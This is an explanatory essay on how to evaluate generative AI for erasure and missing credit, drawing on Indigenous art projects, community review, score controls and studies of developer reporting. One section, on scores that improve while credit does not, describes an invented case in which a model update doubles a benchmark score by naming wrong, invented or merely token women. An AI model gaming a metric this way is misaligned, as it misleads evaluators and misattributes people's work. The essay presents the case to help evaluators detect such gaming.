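Evaluators can also check whether a second method gives a similar answer. In the hospital, an evaluator who counts names automatically could ask a colleague to read 50 transcripts and note who proposed what. Any cases where the two methods differ are worth reading. For example, the software may have missed a summary that credits "one of the porters", which gives some recognition to Rosa's group but not to Rosa herself.

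The second method must not share the first one's weaknesses. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its scores would probably match those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes, but the match would not be evidence that arrests are a good substitute for crimes. The two C4 audits that used the same dialect-labelling software had this problem. An AI judge built on the same model as the system it grades has it too. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) warn in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* that this can amplify the blind spots the two share.

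A control is a comparison in which the evaluator expects no gap. The simplest is to split one group at random, such as male physicists, and test whether the model names one half more often. At the usual threshold, about 5% of such splits should show a significant gap. If 30% do, the evaluator has probably counted repeated mentions as independent, because a famous physicist who appears in every answer adds all of those mentions to one half. In that case, a significant gap between men and women may be no more meaningful than the gaps between random halves.

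Controls can also test a rival explanation. If little-known men get as little credit as little-known women, the metric may be measuring fame rather than gender bias. Jacobs and Wallach describe a harmful failure of this kind in American healthcare, where software chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Only 18% of the patients one such system chose were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Costs reflected access to care as well as need, and Black patients had less access. Citations are a poor measure of contribution for much the same reason.

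If a test finds no gap, the evaluator needs to check that it can detect a known one. They can delete the proposers' names from 20 of 100 good summaries and count how many of the deletions the test finds.

### A link to real consequences

If a score measures harm, it should predict something outside the test. The hospital could show half its staff the summary that leaves Rosa out and the other half a version that names her, then ask a week later who solved the problem with the vans. If far fewer people in the first group remember Rosa, the omission matters. If the answers are the same, perhaps because everyone already knew the story, this harm is probably small. Rosa could still be hurt later if someone uses the summary to decide on promotions.

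Jacobs and Wallach also ask what happens when people act on a measurement. American school districts used scores like Clifford's to decide which teachers kept their jobs, and some teachers responded by teaching to the test. A score for erasure could have similar effects if a company's reputation depended on it.

### Review by the people concerned

Members of a group can notice errors that these checks will miss. A well-documented example is AIAI, a project that began in 2023 with experiments on the image generator Midjourney. The project was valued at £56,000 and worked with Thydêwá, a Brazilian non-governmental organisation, according to the University of Leeds' project page, *AIAI*. The participants were Indigenous artists, writers, teachers and community leaders from several South American countries.

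Some of the project's prompts were general, such as "Brazil, Indigenous, ritual, dance, smoke", while others named a people, such as the Tikuna or the Kaingang. The title of the preliminary findings, *'These Aren't My Relatives!'*, sums up why the choice of reviewers matters. An outsider could easily count a picture of generic "Indigenous Brazilians" as a success for a prompt about the Kaingang, when someone with Kaingang relatives could tell that it wasn't.

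As well as judging outputs, the project team began designing its own image generator, based on Stable Diffusion, in early 2024, as DHI's *AIAI* describes. University of London Press's *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity*, published in September 2026, includes chapters by the artists and writers in their original Spanish or Portuguese as well as in English. Reviewers who write their own chapters can raise problems that the evaluator did not think to ask about. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) similarly propose dialogue as a way to evaluate culturally specific creative work, going beyond benchmarks and crowdworker studies.

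Reviewers need a clear question. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), blind and low-vision people joined online workshops, each with a sighted partner they already felt comfortable with. The facilitator described each image and asked whether it could represent the object or "should never be shown", and why. The workshops also included real photographs, which serve as a control. If reviewers reject the photographs as often as the generated images, the fault may lie in how the evaluator chose or described the pictures.

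Evaluators should pay reviewers what they would pay any other expert, including for preparation time, and the payment must not depend on the verdict. They should also pay people who look at the material and decide that nobody should score it. Evaluators should name the reviewers who want credit, because thanking them only as "community participants" would repeat the under-crediting that the study is testing for.

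Reviewers will sometimes disagree. If five out of ten accept an image and five think nobody should ever show it, an average rating of "fairly acceptable" describes nobody's view. The evaluator should report the split and the reasons, and look for a pattern, such as older community members objecting to a ceremonial object that younger ones don't recognise. If a community has people with the authority to decide such questions, the evaluator should ask them instead of holding a vote.

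Reviewers may also disagree with the metric. It makes sense to trust them on whether an output misrepresents their community, and the metric on how often something happens, since a few dozen images are too few to judge a rate by eye. Suppose software finds traditional dress in 90% of a model's pictures of a people, but community members reject 30 of 50 pictures chosen at random from that 90% because the dress is wrong. The share of all the pictures with acceptable dress is about 36% (0.90 × 0.40), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 25% to 48%. The evaluator should report this figure and stop using the software's count as a measure of good representation.

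### What testimony can establish

Artists' own accounts are evidence that people have experienced harm, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. In *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (O'Malley, 2026), Koyah Morgan-Banke, a model and designer from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations, says she competes with computer-generated models for work. She calls AI's effect on creative fields "horrifying", though she welcomes it in science. There is no good reason to doubt that she faces this competition, but her account can't establish how much work other Nuu-chah-nulth artists have lost. Losing work to a generated model is also a different harm from going uncredited.

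In New Zealand, *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (Husband, 2026) reported alarm among Indigenous artists and intellectual property experts about AI's use of Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music. The song datasets that Reisner made searchable give this concern some independent support, but neither source shows how often a music generator draws on these artists' recordings.

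Testimony is also a good source of things to test. A Rohingya participant in *Back to the Communities* said he had tried "almost every AI platform" and kept getting something very different from the Rohingya images he had described. An evaluator could estimate how often this happens by running prompts like his many times on current systems and asking several Rohingya people to judge the results.

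Some criticisms are about consent rather than how often AI fails to credit people. Sinclair (2026), in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's creations without their consent. This objection would still apply to a model that named every creator correctly.

### When a community does not want to be visible

Most of the metrics described so far improve when a group appears more often, but appearing more often is a worse result for a community that doesn't want its work in the training data or outputs. Another participant in *Back to the Communities* suggested that models should refuse to generate anything about a community that has not allowed it.

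Ranking models by visibility can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that eight out of ten communities want a model to depict their ceremonies and two do not. Model A depicts all ten. Model B depicts seven of the eight and declines to depict the two. A has the higher visibility score, at 100% against 70%, but B respects the wishes of nine communities and A only eight. If the two communities consider the images a serious violation, a difference of one probably understates how much better B is.

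The same refusal would be erasure for the Rohingya man, who wanted the images. An evaluator therefore has to find out what each community wants before scoring, for instance by checking for a Traditional Knowledge label or asking its representatives. Without that information, refusals should be recorded in a separate column, because a developer could otherwise describe any gap in its model as respect. The model should also distinguish a lack of information about a community from a lack of its permission, since better training data could fix only the first.

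A community's wishes can also depend on how its work is used. It might refuse to let a model reproduce a design but still want to be named in an answer about the design's history. Up Here's *Safe Mode* (2026) reports that Inuit and First Nations people are wary of AI but are using it to help save their languages.

The Yawanawa, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, chose to collaborate with the artist Refik Anadol on *Winds of Yawanawa* (2023). Anadol used paintings by the sisters Nawashahu and Mukashahu Yawanawa as source images for an AI model. In *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol*, Di Liscia (2026) asked the participants how they reconciled this with AI's effects on Indigenous land. Chief Nixiwaka replied that technology will keep growing whether or not Indigenous people take part, and that they can influence decisions from the inside. Mariana Maia,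 who helped to structure the collaboration, accepted that its benefits don't cancel out AI's environmental harm, but thought it also mattered who has a voice, who is recognised as an author and who benefits.

Everyone who answered took part in the project, so their account of its benefits isn't independent. But an evaluator could use the project as a clear test of credit by asking models who made *Winds of Yawanawa* and counting how many name only Anadol.

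### Scores that improve while credit does not

A developer can raise a model's score by adding names to its answers. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions about discoveries women made and scores a model by how many answers name a woman. The figures below are invented.

| Out of 100 answers | Before an update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Name at least one woman | 40 | 80 |
| Name the woman who made the discovery | 36 | 48 |
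| Also state what she did | 34 | 35 |

The score has doubled, but only one more answer properly credits the right person. In 32 of the answers after the update, every woman named is either the wrong person or invented. The tests that asked for women only suggest that invented names are a real risk when a model is pushed to name more women. Another 13 answers name the right woman without describing her contribution, perhaps in a closing sentence such as "Women including Lise Meitner also worked in this field." A count of names treats these token mentions the same as proper credit.

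Evaluators can make a test harder to game by scoring both whether the name is right and whether the answer connects it to the work. They can also keep some questions private, write new ones for each round, and add a task that the developer had no reason to prepare for. If the score rises on the published questions but not on the private ones, the model has probably learned the published questions specifically.

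Real improvements in outputs can also leave the original injustice in place. Liu and colleagues cite a warning by Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a scholar of data ethics, that talk of inclusion can weaken challenges to injustice. The hospital could fix its summaries so that they always name the porters, and still ignore the porters when deciding whom to promote.

### How rarely developers run these tests

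The 2024 review by Rauh and colleagues covered more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It found 95 evaluations of harms from representation and toxicity, 23% of which measured links between binary gender and occupation. This was partly because researchers used two popular tests, Winogender and WinoBias, as general tests of bias, though others had built them to study how software works out whom a pronoun refers to. The review found only four evaluations of audio and none of video, so music was almost completely untested.

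The best recent evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers described no evaluation of bias in 125 of the 186 release reports (67%), and reported nothing on labellers' working conditions in 171 (92%).

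Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference in quality, because the sample included outside studies only if they contained an evaluation, while release reports without one scored zero. Judging by the paper's quarterly averages, the 61 release reports that covered bias scored about 2.1, so the main problem is that most developers report nothing about bias.

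Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias had declined over successive releases from Meta, Google and Anthropic. One interviewee at a company said of bias, "it's something we downplay", and blamed the political climate. Reporting recovered somewhat at the end of the period. The average for July to September 2025 was the highest since early 2023, but that average is based on only 11 releases.

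None of the seven subjects covers credit for creators. The mapping leaves out the part of Solaiman and colleagues' framework that mentions community erasure and uncredited work, so it can't show how many developers test for missing credit. It also includes no releases from 2026.

Developers' own researchers sometimes study erasure. Rida Qadri, who led the study of travel advice and city descriptions, works at Google and tested Google's models. But the study came out in 2025, years after those models, so people deciding at release whether to use them didn't have the results.

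### What a report must state

Reuel and colleagues gave full marks only to reports that discussed assumptions and limits, and described their data, metric, experiment and annotators well enough for a reader to understand or repeat the work. A report on a test of erasure or credit needs a few more details, because the final number depends heavily on choices that a reader can't see in it.

| What to state | What it lets a reader judge |
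|---|---|
| The target, the better alternative and the injustice that the output would repeat | Whether the result would count as erasure at all |
| The groups, who chose them and how people were assigned to them | Whether the test could have missed a gap within a group |
| The reference distribution, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results | Whether a different choice would reverse the verdict |
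| The model version, dates, settings and every wording of the prompts | Whether someone else could repeat the test |
| Raw counts and confidence intervals, including refusals and invented names | Whether the gap could be chance, and what the evaluator left out |
| The result of every check, including the ones that failed | How far to trust the measurement |
| Who reviewed the outputs, how the evaluator found and paid them, and where they disagreed | Whose judgement the result rests on |
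| Which communities asked for exclusion | Whether a low count is a fault |
| Who paid for the evaluation | Whether anyone had a stake in the outcome |

Some of this information could expose people. An evaluator can state how many reviewers belonged to a community without naming those who want to stay anonymous, and can keep some prompts private as long as the report gives their number and type.

The result can be short. For the hospital, it might read: "Porters made 12 of the 32 adopted proposals and managers made 20. The summaries named the proposer for 3 of the porters' proposals and 14 of the managers'. Two annotators agreed on all 32. Three porters read the summaries and thought one of the three credits to porters was too vague. Managers usually spoke for longer, and we did not test whether this explains the gap."
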